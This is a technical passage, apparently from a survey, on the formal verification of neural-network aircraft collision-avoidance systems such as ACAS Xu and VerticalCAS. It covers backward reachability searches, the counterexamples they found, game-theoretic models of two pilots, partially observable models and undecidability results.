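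More properties of the same kind would not help much, because each covers so little. If each input is spread evenly over the range the networks were trained for, property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of that range. It also applies too late, since the aircraft meet in less than a second at the speeds it specifies. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 ft sideways in that time, so the aircraft pass within 200 ft of each other whichever way it turns. If they are at the same altitude, the result is an NMAC even when the network satisfies property 3.

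Open-loop checks can establish separation if they are first derived from the aircraft's motion, as with the safe regions and envelopes for VerticalCAS. Another approach is to include the motion in the check itself. The competition's new input format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows a property to refer to several applications of a network, so a single query could in principle cover a few seconds of flight. The run above would need 61 applications.

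### Searching backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran make the problem manageable by rounding the state to a grid before it reaches the network and by starting from collisions instead of all possible encounters.

Rounding gives every state in a grid cell the advisory for the cell's centre. A program can therefore run the network once per cell to find out what the system does there, without splitting ReLU cases, and the size and type of the network hardly matter. Working backwards helps because the collision states cover a small region. An NMAC happens inside a circle with a radius of 500 ft, while an encounter could begin anywhere beyond the system's range of 60,760 ft.

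Their model has five assumptions:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed.
- The sensors are perfect.
- The ownship obeys each advisory exactly and at once.
- A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn 3.

The search then goes as follows.

1. **Divide up the collisions.** Place the intruder at the origin, flying east. This loses nothing, since only relative positions and headings matter. Divide the ownship's possible positions, headings and speeds, and the intruder's speeds, into cells. With a grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, this takes 4 × 240 × 11 × 12 cells. Each cell has five possible previous advisories and two vertical cases: either the aircraft stay at the same altitude, or the time to loss of vertical separation (τ) falls to zero at the collision. The total is 1,267,200 starting sets.
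2. **Go back one second.** Work out where the aircraft must have been, given the advisory in force during that second.
3. **Ask the network.** Cover the earlier set with grid cells. For each cell, and for each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the network at the centre. Keep the cell if the network issues the advisory that step 2 assumed, and drop it otherwise.
4. **Repeat** from whatever remains. If the network agreed in every cell, the set can stay whole. If it disagreed in some, the search continues separately from each cell that survived.
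5. **Stop** when nothing remains, in which case no encounter leads to that collision, or when a surviving cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft. The search has then found a complete path from a legitimate start to an NMAC.
6. **Replay.** Take a point from that starting set and simulate it with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is genuine. If not, halve one of the grid spacings and search again.

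For example, suppose an encounter ends with the ownship 200 ft north of the intruder. Both are flying east, the ownship at 100 ft/s and the intruder at 1,100 ft/s, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". One second earlier, the ownship was 1,000 ft ahead of the intruder and still 200 ft to the north. If the network would have advised a turn there, the collision could not have happened this way. If it would have advised "clear of conflict", the search goes back another second.

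Step 2 is exact because of a choice of variables. Turning flight is nonlinear when the state contains a heading, but it becomes linear when the state contains the two components of velocity, u and w:

x˙ = u, y˙ = w, u˙ = −cw, w˙ = cu

Here c is the turn rate, which stays fixed between advisories. One second of flight therefore multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, and going back one second multiplies it by the inverse. Both multiplications turn a set with flat sides into another set with flat sides.

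If the search finds no path, the system with rounding is safe, because the search would have kept any path to a collision at every step. Bak and Tran prove that repeated refinement ends with either a proof of safety or a genuine counterexample. Suppose all the starting states in a small ball follow the same sequence of advisories into a collision. Because the matrices are invertible, these states end up filling a region with nonzero volume, and a fine enough grid has a cell entirely inside that region. Tracing the cell backwards leads into the ball.

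The guarantee holds only for aircraft whose software actually rounds its inputs. With a 500 ft grid, the network can receive a position that is off by up to 354 ft. This error is trivial at a range of ten miles, but at 1,000 ft it can shift the intruder's bearing by about 20 degrees.

### What the search found

Bak and Tran set out to prove the whole operating range safe. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the first counterexample usually appeared in under a minute, and it was still a collision when they replayed it without rounding. Three of the published runs are:

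| Encounter | Ownship's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Duration (s) | Final distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder from ahead and to the left | 140 | 1,113 | 58 | 309 |
| Intruder from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61 | 254 |
| Fast ownship, with τ falling from 75 s | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | 498.5 |

In the first run, the networks advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this by letting the turn begin earlier. But the direction of the turn looks like the bigger fault, since the ownship still had 56 seconds to get 500 ft out of the way. Turning right put the ownship on almost the same heading as the intruder, which then caught up from behind. Starting from the published state, a steady weak left turn from the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 2,500 ft apart.

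The tail chase in the second run also shows a weakness in how designers measure these systems. They usually simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the number of NMACs, but a system can do very well on that comparison and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With a grid of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million starting sets. The system was unsafe at 950 to 1,000 ft/s, and refining the grid produced the third run in the table. That run is an NMAC by only 1.5 ft, so a slightly different aircraft might well avoid one.

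In a fourth run, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder flies at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and its bearing jumps from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran regard this jump as a strong candidate for the cause.

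Random simulation rarely finds such collisions. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each vertical case, under the same ideal assumptions. Batches with both aircraft at the same altitude averaged 17 NMACs. With τ falling, there were about seven in all 150 million encounters. The simulations also missed extreme speeds. No intruder in a same-altitude collision was slower than 928 ft/s, and no ownship was faster than 452 ft/s, although the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 ft/s.

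The search also takes much less computation than forward reachability over a whole state space. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 227 processor-hours to analyse HorizontalCAS, with smaller networks and both speeds fixed. For the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds. That is about two processor-hours if all 128 processors were in use throughout, or roughly a hundredth as much. But Julian and Kochenderfer's method analyses the networks without rounding and can include pilot delay and sensor error.

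### Why easy conditions make the result stronger

A collision found in a study with perfect sensors and an aircraft that always follows advisories is relevant to real flight, because neither sensor error nor a failure to follow advisories can explain it. A safety proof under the same assumptions is weaker evidence, since real flights may not meet them.

Any collision in the ideal model is also possible in a more realistic model that allows sensor error, delayed responses and a turning intruder. The realistic model still permits zero error, zero delay and an intruder that flies straight, so it includes every run of the ideal model. The absence of collisions in the ideal model does not guarantee their absence in the realistic one, which has many other runs. The ideal model also shows that the advisories caused an NMAC, whereas in a simulation with noise, the noise may have caused it.

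In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) measured how much one of these assumptions helps. They proposed eight benchmark cases, from T1, where only the intruder's starting position varies, to T8, where its starting position, its heading and both aircraft's speeds vary. They simulated each case a million times with the aircraft at the same altitude, then repeated the simulations with an intruder that turns at a constant rate.

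| Case | What varies | NMACs per million, intruder flying straight | NMACs per million, intruder in a strong left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | intruder's position | 2,333 | 3,685 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 | 5,203 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 2,258 | 21,898 |
| T6 | both speeds, intruder's heading | 22 | 1,680 |
| T8 | all of these | 8 | 411 |

In T8, which covers the full range, a turning intruder raises the number of NMACs from 8 per million to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the turn. T2 is an exception for this turn, so an intruder flying straight is not the easiest to avoid in every geometry. The 8 per million is consistent with the 17 per 1.5 million in the earlier simulations. The rates for T1 and T3 are much higher because both fix the ownship's speed at about 110 ft/s, where the networks perform badly.

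T8 is hard to falsify by random testing, as Sheikhi and Bak say of all their cases. But in T1, about one random encounter in 430 ends in an NMAC, so even a short run of simulations would probably find one. The cases with τ above 25 seconds are harder to falsify, and in six of those eight, a million simulations found no collision.

The argument from easy conditions needs qualifying because the ideal aircraft starts turning at its full rate instantly, which no real aircraft can do. In this respect, the ideal runs are not a subset of the real ones. The collisions at 254 and 309 ft would probably still happen if each turn started more slowly, but the one at 498.5 ft might not. Sheikhi and Bak have published code for a detailed F-16 model that could test this, although their own experiments use the simple model.

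The other concerns how common such encounters are. In the tail chase, one aircraft flies at 78 mph and the other at 750 mph, which is above the speed of sound at a typical cruising altitude. Both speeds are within the range the networks were trained for, so the failure counts against any claim that they are safe throughout that range, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail in ordinary traffic.

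The safety proof for fast ownships, by contrast, relies on easy conditions, which weaken it. It assumes the intruder never turns, and it checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, the intruder crosses the entire NMAC circle in 0.42 seconds, so it could enter and leave between two checks.

### Forwards from a small box

The usual approach starts from a set of initial states and computes every state that can follow. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did this for ten encounters, including a head-on approach, two tail chases and several intruders converging from the side. They chose speeds and headings that would lead to a collision unless one of the aircraft turned. The aircraft were again at the same altitude, so the analysis used only five of the 45 networks, which issued a new advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

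Two tools, NNV and nnenum, both found all ten encounters safe. With NNV, the ownship's starting position could vary by 100 ft in each direction, and the analysis began shortly before the first turn to reduce computation. In the encounter with an intruder approaching from behind, the reachable sets kept splitting until the computer ran out of memory, so the position could vary along only one axis. With nnenum, the position could vary by 5,000 ft along one axis and 200 ft along the other. nnenum splits a set whenever the network could give more than one advisory, and the smaller pieces are then less likely to need splitting again.

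These results are consistent with the collisions that Bak and Tran found, because each result covers only one pair of speeds and a small region of airspace. The tail chase that both tools found safe has an intruder at 900 ft/s behind an ownship at 463 ft/s. The tail chase that ends in an NMAC has speeds of 1,100 and 114 ft/s. A safety proof for the first case is therefore not evidence that the second is safe, even though a test plan would list both as "intruder tail chase".

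The nnenum results are also a little weaker than proofs because the tool replaces the aircraft's curved motion with a local linear approximation, and a strict proof would need a bound on the error. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that the approximation is accurate because the sets are small, and they cite the sets' close match with simulated runs as evidence.

Forward methods have the advantage of analysing the networks as they are. Sheikhi and Bak note that rounding scales well here but may not suit controllers with more inputs, because each added input multiplies the number of cells. In 2023 they judged that the tools that verify closed-loop systems without rounding could not handle the full problem, T8.

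### The reply that this is only a prototype

Bak and Tran's title describes the networks as a compression of an early prototype. The certified ACAS Xu uses tables, and Boniol and colleagues found that five of these networks often disagree with the certified tables when a turn is needed. The collisions are therefore not evidence that the fielded system is unsafe.

These results are still evidence about how far people can trust a compressed controller. In simulations, the networks had almost the same NMAC rate as the table they came from, but an average does not reveal individual failures, such as a tail chase that the system turns into an NMAC. It is unclear whether the original table would have made the same mistake, because the replays use only the networks. The jump at −π and π looks like a compression fault, since a table can treat the two bearings as the same entry, but the wrong turns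 could have come from either the table or the compression.

Running the backward search on the table itself would answer this. The method doesn't depend on the controller's internal structure, and a table that uses the nearest grid point already rounds its inputs. The certified tables would be a more useful target but a harder one, because the full specification has a far larger state space and the real system adds tracking software and coordination between aircraft.

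### Keeping the table where the network fails

Some designers accept that a network will make mistakes and store the correct advisories for those cases in a small table. Christensen and colleagues call such a hybrid a safety net. The software first looks up each state in the table, issues the stored advisory if there is one, and otherwise runs the network.

The original version, from an earlier study, used verifiers to build its exceptions. It divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, for aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 ft/s. A fast approximate verifier tried to prove that the network agreed with the full table throughout each box, and Reluplex and another exact solver worked on the boxes it left undecided. Any box still without a proof went into the exceptions. This is a sensible use of verification, because an inconclusive answer uses some extra memory without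 reducing safety. The exceptions took up only 39 to 162 kB, while the networks needed 122 to 218 MB.

In the 2026 version, Christensen and colleagues no longer use verifiers. Instead, they run the network at every grid point of the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS tables and store each point where it is wrong. The best networks, with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units, give the right output for at least 97% of the points. The complete hybrid of network and stored points is almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for HorizontalCAS and more than 10 times smaller for VerticalCAS, which is small enough for current avionics.

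They describe the outputs as 100% correct across the discretised input space, which means that the hybrid gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point. Between grid points, the network could still give a different advisory. The earlier version did not have this gap because it covered whole boxes. Rounding each input to the nearest grid point before the lookup would close the gap and make the hybrid behave exactly like the table.

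This is valuable for certification because, if the regulator accepts the table as the specification, checking every entry tests the requirement completely, which no set of ten properties could do. But a safety net also reproduces the table's mistakes. If the table would turn an aircraft into the path of a faster one, the hybrid will do the same, so someone still has to show in closed loop that the table keeps aircraft apart.

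Size may also become a problem again, because the full specifications are up to 10,000 times larger than these two research tables. If a network were still wrong at 3% of the points, the exceptions alone would have up to 300 times as many entries as the whole research table. Boniol and colleagues' exact decision diagrams need no network, so a safety net must outperform them to be worth using.

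## Two aircraft with chance and separate aims

The formula ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe treats the intruder's pilot as an opponent, but in practice both pilots want to avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The coalition formula ⟪own, int⟫Xᵏ safe instead assumes that each pilot will do whatever the joint plan requires, even if another action would suit that pilot better. Bounded ATL* also has no probabilities, so it cannot describe a pilot who usually follows advisories but sometimes ignores one.

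In neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games, each agent has its own aim and some events happen by chance. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) introduced these games in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, for two players with directly opposed aims. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* then extended them to aims that differ without being directly opposed, and applied them to VCAS[2].

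### VCAS[2] as a game

Unlike in a neural interpreted system, an agent's next local state can depend on chance, and each agent collects rewards, which are numbers attached to states and actions. Each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. Each agent has finitely many local states, so all continuous quantities belong to the environment.

In the VCAS[2] game, the environment's state contains the altitude difference, both climb rates and τ. A pilot's local state is a level of trust in the advisories, from 1 to 4. Following an advisory raises the level by one with probability 1 − ε, and ignoring an advisory lowers it by one with the same probability, within the 1 to 4 range. Otherwise the level does not change. Each pilot has a separate ε.

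The paper's appendix also lists which accelerations go with which advisory, a detail that Akintunde and colleagues left out:

| Advisory | Accelerations (ft/s²) |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −3, +3 |
| Do not climb; descend at 1500 ft/min or more | −9.33, −7.33 |
| Do not descend; climb at 1500 ft/min or more | +7.33, +9.33 |
| Strengthen descent to 1500 or 2500 ft/min | −11.7, −9.7 |
| Strengthen climb to 1500 or 2500 ft/min | +9.7, +11.7 |

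The game adds zero acceleration as a third option and always counts it as ignoring the advisory. This is a crude test of compliance, because a pilot can lose trust even when flying on after being told "clear of conflict" or when holding a climb that is already at the required rate.

In this version the networks issue new advisories before the pilots act, whereas Akintunde and colleagues describe the opposite order. The game's code extends VENMAS, so VENMAS may also use this order. That would help explain VENMAS's puzzling running times from 50 ft.

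### Equilibria in one encounter

Consider again the two aircraft one step from meeting, which pass safely only if one pilot climbs and the other descends. Suppose that an NMAC costs each pilot 100 points and that climbing costs 2 points of fuel. The first number in each cell is the ownship's reward:

| | Intruder climbs | Intruder descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownship climbs** | −102, −102 | −2, 0 |
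| **Ownship descends** | 0, −2 | −100, −100 |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. It is an equilibrium for the ownship to climb and the intruder to descend. The ownship's pilot would like to save the fuel used in climbing, but would lose 100 points by descending instead. It is also an equilibrium for the ownship to descend and the intruder to climb.

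In a third equilibrium, each pilot climbs with probability 0.49. Each pilot then has an expected reward of −51 from either choice, so neither can gain by switching. This equilibrium is still very unsafe, because the pilots make the same choice about half the time, and every such match results in an NMAC.

Social welfare, the sum of the players' expected rewards, is −2 for the first two equilibria and −102 for the third. Looking for the equilibrium with the highest social welfare rules out the third, but doesn't determine which of the first two the pilots should use.

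A correlated equilibrium solves that problem with a shared signal that recommends an action to each player, chosen so that nobody gains by disobeying. The pilots could use a coin toss, with the ownship climbing on heads and the intruder climbing on tails. They would then never choose the same action, and each would expect −1. The coordination messages between real collision-avoidance systems serve a similar purpose, but VCAS[2] leaves them out.

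A signal can also make an outcome fairer. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three cars at a junction, where the second car's path crosses the paths of the other two. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest social welfare, the second car always yields, and the rewards are 5, −5 and 5. Without a signal, the equilibrium with the smallest differences between the drivers' rewards gives each driver between −10 and −9, because they nearly always yield. With a signal that gives each direction priority half the time, all three get 0.

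### Solving the game backwards

The algorithm first unfolds the game from one exact starting state by computing every state that the pilots' choices and chance can lead to, running the networks to get the advisories. Since it evaluates each network only at single points, it can handle any type of network and never has to encode a ReLU. However, the answer holds only for that starting state, whereas VENMAS covers a whole interval of altitudes.

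Backward induction then works from the end of the game to the start:

1. Record each pilot's reward in every final state.
2. Go back one second. For each state there, build a table like the one for climbing and descending, with a cell for every pair of accelerations. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state.
3. Find the equilibrium of that table with the highest social welfare, and record its strategies and expected rewards.
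4. Repeat until the starting state.

The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means the strategies form an equilibrium from every state in the unfolding, even states the players will never reach if they follow those strategies. Every finite game of this kind has one. But picking the best equilibrium at each state can give a poor result for the game as a whole.

The paper proves this with a two-stage game between two agents. State M, in the second stage, has three equilibria. The first gives the agents rewards of 0 and 8, and the second gives them 5 and 2. The third gives the second agent less than 8 and the first agent no more than 0. Backward induction selects 0 and 8 because these rewards have the highest sum.

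In the first stage, agent 1 decides whether the game goes to M or to an ending that gives 1 to agent 1 and 1 + φ to agent 2, where φ is negative. Agent 1 expects 0 at M, so it chooses the ending that gives it 1. If φ is −1000, the agents get 1 and −999. If they had planned to use the equilibrium that gives them 5 and 2 at M, agent 1 would have gone there, and the total would have been 7 instead of −998. Since φ can be as low as we like, the result of backward induction can be arbitrarily bad.

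The best overall plan thus requires the agents to accept a total of 7 at M, although an equilibrium with a total of 8 is available once they arrive. The plan is still an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by abandoning it alone.

### Frozen subgame improvement

An exact method has to choose the equilibria at all states together, which it can do with one nonlinear program. The variables are the probabilities of the actions and the expected rewards at every point in the unfolding. The constraints require that no agent can gain by deviating anywhere, and the objective is the social welfare at the start. For four seconds of VCAS[2] without chance, a plain tree has 1 + 9 + 81 + 729 = 820 points at which the pilots choose. The paper's formulas then give up to 6,560 variables and 27,880 constraints for Nash equilibria.

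Frozen subgame improvement solves a series of smaller programs instead. It starts from any subgame-perfect equilibrium that backward induction finds. It then picks one path through the tree, freezes the strategies and values everywhere else, and searches for the best equilibrium along that path. It replaces the old values with the new ones and repeats the process on another path, for a preset number of rounds. After every round, the strategies still form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and social welfare never falls.

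In the two-stage game, one round on the path through M is enough because the program can change the plan at M and agent 1's first choice together. This raises the total from −998 to 7. In a larger game, an improvement may require changes on several paths at once, so the algorithm can stop before it reaches the best equilibrium.

The paper's evidence for frozen subgame improvement comes from a parking problem. Two cars head for two spaces on a small grid, and the second car earns a bonus for visiting a certain cell. With six steps and correlated equilibria, backward induction produced a plan in which the second car collected the bonus but had too little time left to park. Frozen subgame improvement found a plan with a higher total reward in which both cars parked. The aircraft results in the next table come from backward induction.

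Verifying a given equilibrium is a separate problem. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025) study it for games with finitely many states in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*. They show that checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, while checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, which is as hard as computing a subgame-perfect one. This is surprising, since every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. They attribute the difference to the Nash check having steps that must run in sequence, whereas much of the subgame-perfect check can run in parallel.

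### What the aircraft experiments found

In the first VCAS[2] experiment, equilibrium strategies reached safe separation sooner than worst-case ones. To see why, suppose the aircraft start 50 ft apart with the published climb rates, and both advisories stay at "clear of conflict". If both pilots accelerate away from each other at 3 ft/s², the separation after one, two and three seconds is 63, 82 and 107 ft. If the intruder's pilot works against the ownship and copies its acceleration, the separation grows by only 10 ft a second and is still on the edge of the 100 ft band after five seconds.

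However, both pilots in this experiment had the same aim, since each received the altitude difference at the chosen time as a reward. When rewards are identical, the best joint plan is always an equilibrium, because any change that helped one pilot would help both. The experiment therefore compared what the two pilots can achieve together with what the ownship's pilot can guarantee alone. Two cooperating pilots can never do worse than one pilot facing an opponent, so only the size of the gap was unknown in advance.

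A second experiment gave the pilots individual rewards for separation, trust and saving fuel. It started at 50 ft with full trust and two to four seconds left before the loss of horizontal separation. This is the end of an encounter, which the earlier VCAS[2] checks never reached. The strategies led to separations of 82, 123 and 199 ft in the games of two, three and four seconds. The pilots followed every advisory in the two shorter games. In the four-second game they ignored 25% of advisories without uncertainty and 20% with it. The table gives the size of each unfolding and the computing times in seconds:

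| Length of game (s) | ε for ownship, intruder | States | Finding correlated equilibria | Finding Nash equilibria | Constructing the unfolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0 | 157 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 251 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 836 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0 | 1,622 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.2 | 3,174 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
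| 4 | 0, 0 | 6,997 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0 | 16,028 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 273.8 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.2 | 36,639 | 5.8 | 26.7 | 1,497.2 |

Each pilot has three options, so the number of states grows about ninefold each second, and chance adds further branches. At four seconds, uncertainty about both pilots makes the unfolding five times larger, and constructing it takes 41 times as long. Even then, finding the equilibria takes less than half a minute. Correlated equilibria are quicker to find because each state needs only a linear program, whereas finding the best Nash equilibrium requires listing every Nash equilibrium.

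The separation is the same whatever the value of ε, which is unsurprising because chance affects only the trust levels in the model. Trust affects the rewards, but not the available accelerations, the motion of the aircraft or the advisories. A pilot with low trust is more likely to ignore an advisory only if the rewards make it worthwhile. The experiment therefore shows how much computing time chance adds, but provides little evidence about how unreliable pilots affect safety.

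The final separation of 199 ft may be an artefact of the rewards. Up to 200 ft, a pilot is rewarded for separation and trust. Beyond 200 ft, the formula in the appendix drops both rewards and penalises acceleration, so a pilot scores higher at 199 ft than at 201 ft. In one of the published four-second strategies, the ownship's pilot ignores the third advisory, and the paper notes the lower fuel consumption. But the formula doesn't penalise fuel use below 200 ft, so the incentive to stay under the limit seems a better explanation. Keeping the reward level above 200 ft would remove that incentive.

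The probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 are assumed rather than measured from real pilots. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) lets the modeller give an interval for each probability and assumes the worst values within it. The method handles finite-state games, including ones where the players have separate aims. Even if every game within the intervals has a Nash equilibrium, there may be no single set of strategies that is an equilibrium in all of them. For example, strategies that are stable when pilots lose trust 90% of the time may not be stable when they lose it 80% of the time.

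### A pilot who knows only the advisory

All these strategies assume full observation, so each pilot can use the exact altitude difference, both climb rates and the other pilot's trust and advisory. The non-uniform reading of bounded ATL* makes the same assumption.

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) removed this assumption for a single equipped aircraft. Its model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees observations instead of states. The pilot knows the current and previous advisories and the trust level, but not the altitude difference, climb rate or τ, and so must work with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states.

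Suppose the pilot considers four altitudes equally likely and chooses an acceleration. The equations of motion turn these into four new altitudes. If the network would advise "do not climb" at two of them and "clear of conflict" at the other two, hearing "do not climb" rules out the latter two and leaves the former with probability ½ each. The advisory is therefore evidence about the intruder's position as well as an instruction.

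To compute these updates over a continuous range, the method divides the state space into polyhedra, regions with flat sides, in which the network always gives the same advisory. It then calculates lower and upper bounds on the best achievable reward and refines the regions until the bounds are close. This takes a lot of computation, so Yan and colleagues trained nine small networks, each with one hidden layer of 16 units, instead of the seven layers of 45 units in VCAS[2]. The method also requires the regions' sides to stay flat as the aircraft move, and the turns in HorizontalCAS would curve them.

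The intruder climbed at a constant 30 ft/s, and the only reward was a penalty of 1000 for being within 100 ft in altitude during the last second. The tool took between two and 25 minutes when it started from four to six possible states, and 17 to 40 minutes when it started from a whole region of possible states. In the strategies that Yan and colleagues examined, the ownship descended and avoided the NMAC, sometimes narrowly.

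When the pilot could choose any of 15 accelerations, the strategies followed the advisories only 0 to 33% of the time. Yan and colleagues argue that many different accelerations avoid the collision equally well, so this low rate does not make the advisories bad. The pilot also earns no reward for complying. To test whether advisories help, a study would have to restrict the pilot to the recommended accelerations or reward compliance.

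Discounting matters more for safety. Each second of delay multiplies a reward by 0.75, so a certain NMAC 20 seconds ahead counts as a loss of only 3.2 points, and a one-in-four chance of it as 0.8. For one set of four starting states, the final bounds were −1.23 and 0, which alone could not rule out such a distant NMAC from one of the four. A safety claim therefore has to be based on following the strategy's runs rather than on its score.

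### An opponent who sees everything

Adding a second pilot with limited information means the ownship's pilot must form beliefs about the intruder's position and about what the intruder's pilot believes. The intruder's pilot in turn has beliefs about the first pilot's beliefs, and so on without end.

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, avoid this regress by letting one agent see everything. That agent knows what the other has observed, so it can reconstruct the other's beliefs exactly. Because the two agents have opposite aims, the analysis gives the worst case for the agent that relies on the neural network. In VCAS[2], the ownship's pilot would hear only the advisories, while the intruder would see everything and try to cause an NMAC.

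They tested the method on other problems. In a pursuit game, the pursuer used a network to work out which of nine grid cells it was in. With a poorly trained network, it repeatedly misjudged its position, and the evader exploited the errors. In a driving example, a network estimated how likely a pedestrian was to cross the road from the person's last two positions. The tool often found a safe strategy for the car, but in one case the network detected the danger too late for the tool to find a strategy that was always safe. A model with full observation would miss both failures, because it would give the pursuer and the driver the true state.

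*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) keeps this one-sided model but computes strategies during play rather than entirely in advance. Neither version allows separate aims.

A guarantee against every possible behaviour does not need probabilities. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller with limited information in an environment that may behave in the worst possible way. In the main example, a robot must pass through one of two doors in a wall, at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. It learns its height once, from a beacon that reads either 1 too high or 1 too low, and never finds out which. The robot can still succeed by remembering the reading, adding each later movement to it, and steering the total to between 1 and 2. This puts it at the lower door if the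 beacon read too high and at the upper door if the beacon read too low.

Their tool first works out what to remember, then how to act. It solved 29 of 30 problems with continuous states and actions, including altitude control for drones, in a median time of 15.6 seconds. This approach is close to the uniform reading of "can", with memory added. But the observations are simple formulas rather than network outputs, and a second pilot would have to be treated as part of the hostile environment.

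### Two pilots who each hear only their own advisories

The natural version of VCAS[2] has two pilots with limited information and separate aims. Yan and colleagues left games with two partially informed agents to future work and suggested starting with cases where the observations are public.

One approach replaces the players with virtual ones who see only what everybody knows. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses it for games in which every player has private information. Each virtual player chooses a prescription instead of an action. A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the real player might privately know. For example, it could be "accelerate at 9.33 if the advisory is to climb, and at −3 if it is clear of conflict". The real player then applies the rule to its private information. The original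 and virtual games can produce the same runs with the same probabilities, and the virtual players all have the same information.

The difficulty is now the number of prescriptions. Even if the latest advisory is the only private information, a VCAS[2] pilot has 3⁹ = 19,683 prescriptions, because there are nine possible advisories and three accelerations for each. The table that backward induction solves at each state would grow from nine cells to about 387 million.

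## Beyond a fixed horizon and a fixed number of agents

The published checks of VCAS[2] cover two aircraft for at most five seconds. A stronger proof would cover any number of steps or any number of aircraft. Without a limit on steps, verifying neural interpreted systems is undecidable in general, although tools can decide many cases. Without a limit on agents, verification can be reduced to checking a small system if the agents are interchangeable, but aircraft that have to avoid each other do not meet the conditions for this reduction.

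### A Turing machine inside the loop

Akintunde and colleagues prove the first of these limits in their 2021 paper on single agents. They use the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given Turing machine ever stops. No algorithm can do this for every Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

Their proof builds a system that simulates any chosen machine. The system's state is four numbers: the machine's internal state, the symbol under its head, and one decimal for each side of the tape. Every symbol is 0, 1 or 2, and the digits of each decimal are the symbols on that side, starting with the one nearest the head.

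Suppose the left side is 0.21, the head is on a 1, and the right side is 0.02. The machine's rule is to write 2 and move right. The new left side is (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221. The head is now on 0, the first digit of the old right side, and the new right side is 10 × 0.02 − 0 = 0.2. Every operation here is linear except reading the first digit.

A small ReLU network can extract the first digit of the decimal. Let x be ten times the decimal. Because the digits never exceed 2, x lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. The unit y = max(0, 3x − 4) is zero in the first two ranges and at least 2 in the third, so max(0, 1 − y) is 1 if the digit is below 2 and 0 otherwise. A similar pair of units tests whether the digit is below 1. Subtracting both results from 2 gives the digit.

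*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) disputes this step because a ReLU network is continuous and so cannot compute the first digit of every real number. But the decimals in this proof never fall in the gaps between the three ranges, so the network is exact wherever the proof uses it. Hosseini and colleagues base their own undecidability proof on *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017), which showed that most questions about simple ReLU networks with memory are undecidable, including whether two such networks assign the same probability to every text.

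The system reaches the machine's final state exactly when the machine stops. A verifier that could always decide whether a system eventually reaches some state would therefore solve the halting problem. This is true even with one agent, one starting state and no choices. In one version of the proof, the environment does all the computing and the network's output is constant. In another, the network does the computing and the environment only stores the output. The difficulty comes from repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear function to its own output, with no limit on the number of steps.

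The proof also needs numbers with unlimited digits. In double precision, each side of the tape would run out after about 16 cells. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, found a similar result for state space models, a type of network with memory that some language models use. Whether some input sequence can bring such a model to an accepting state is undecidable in general, but decidable if the input has a maximum length or the arithmetic has a fixed number of bits.

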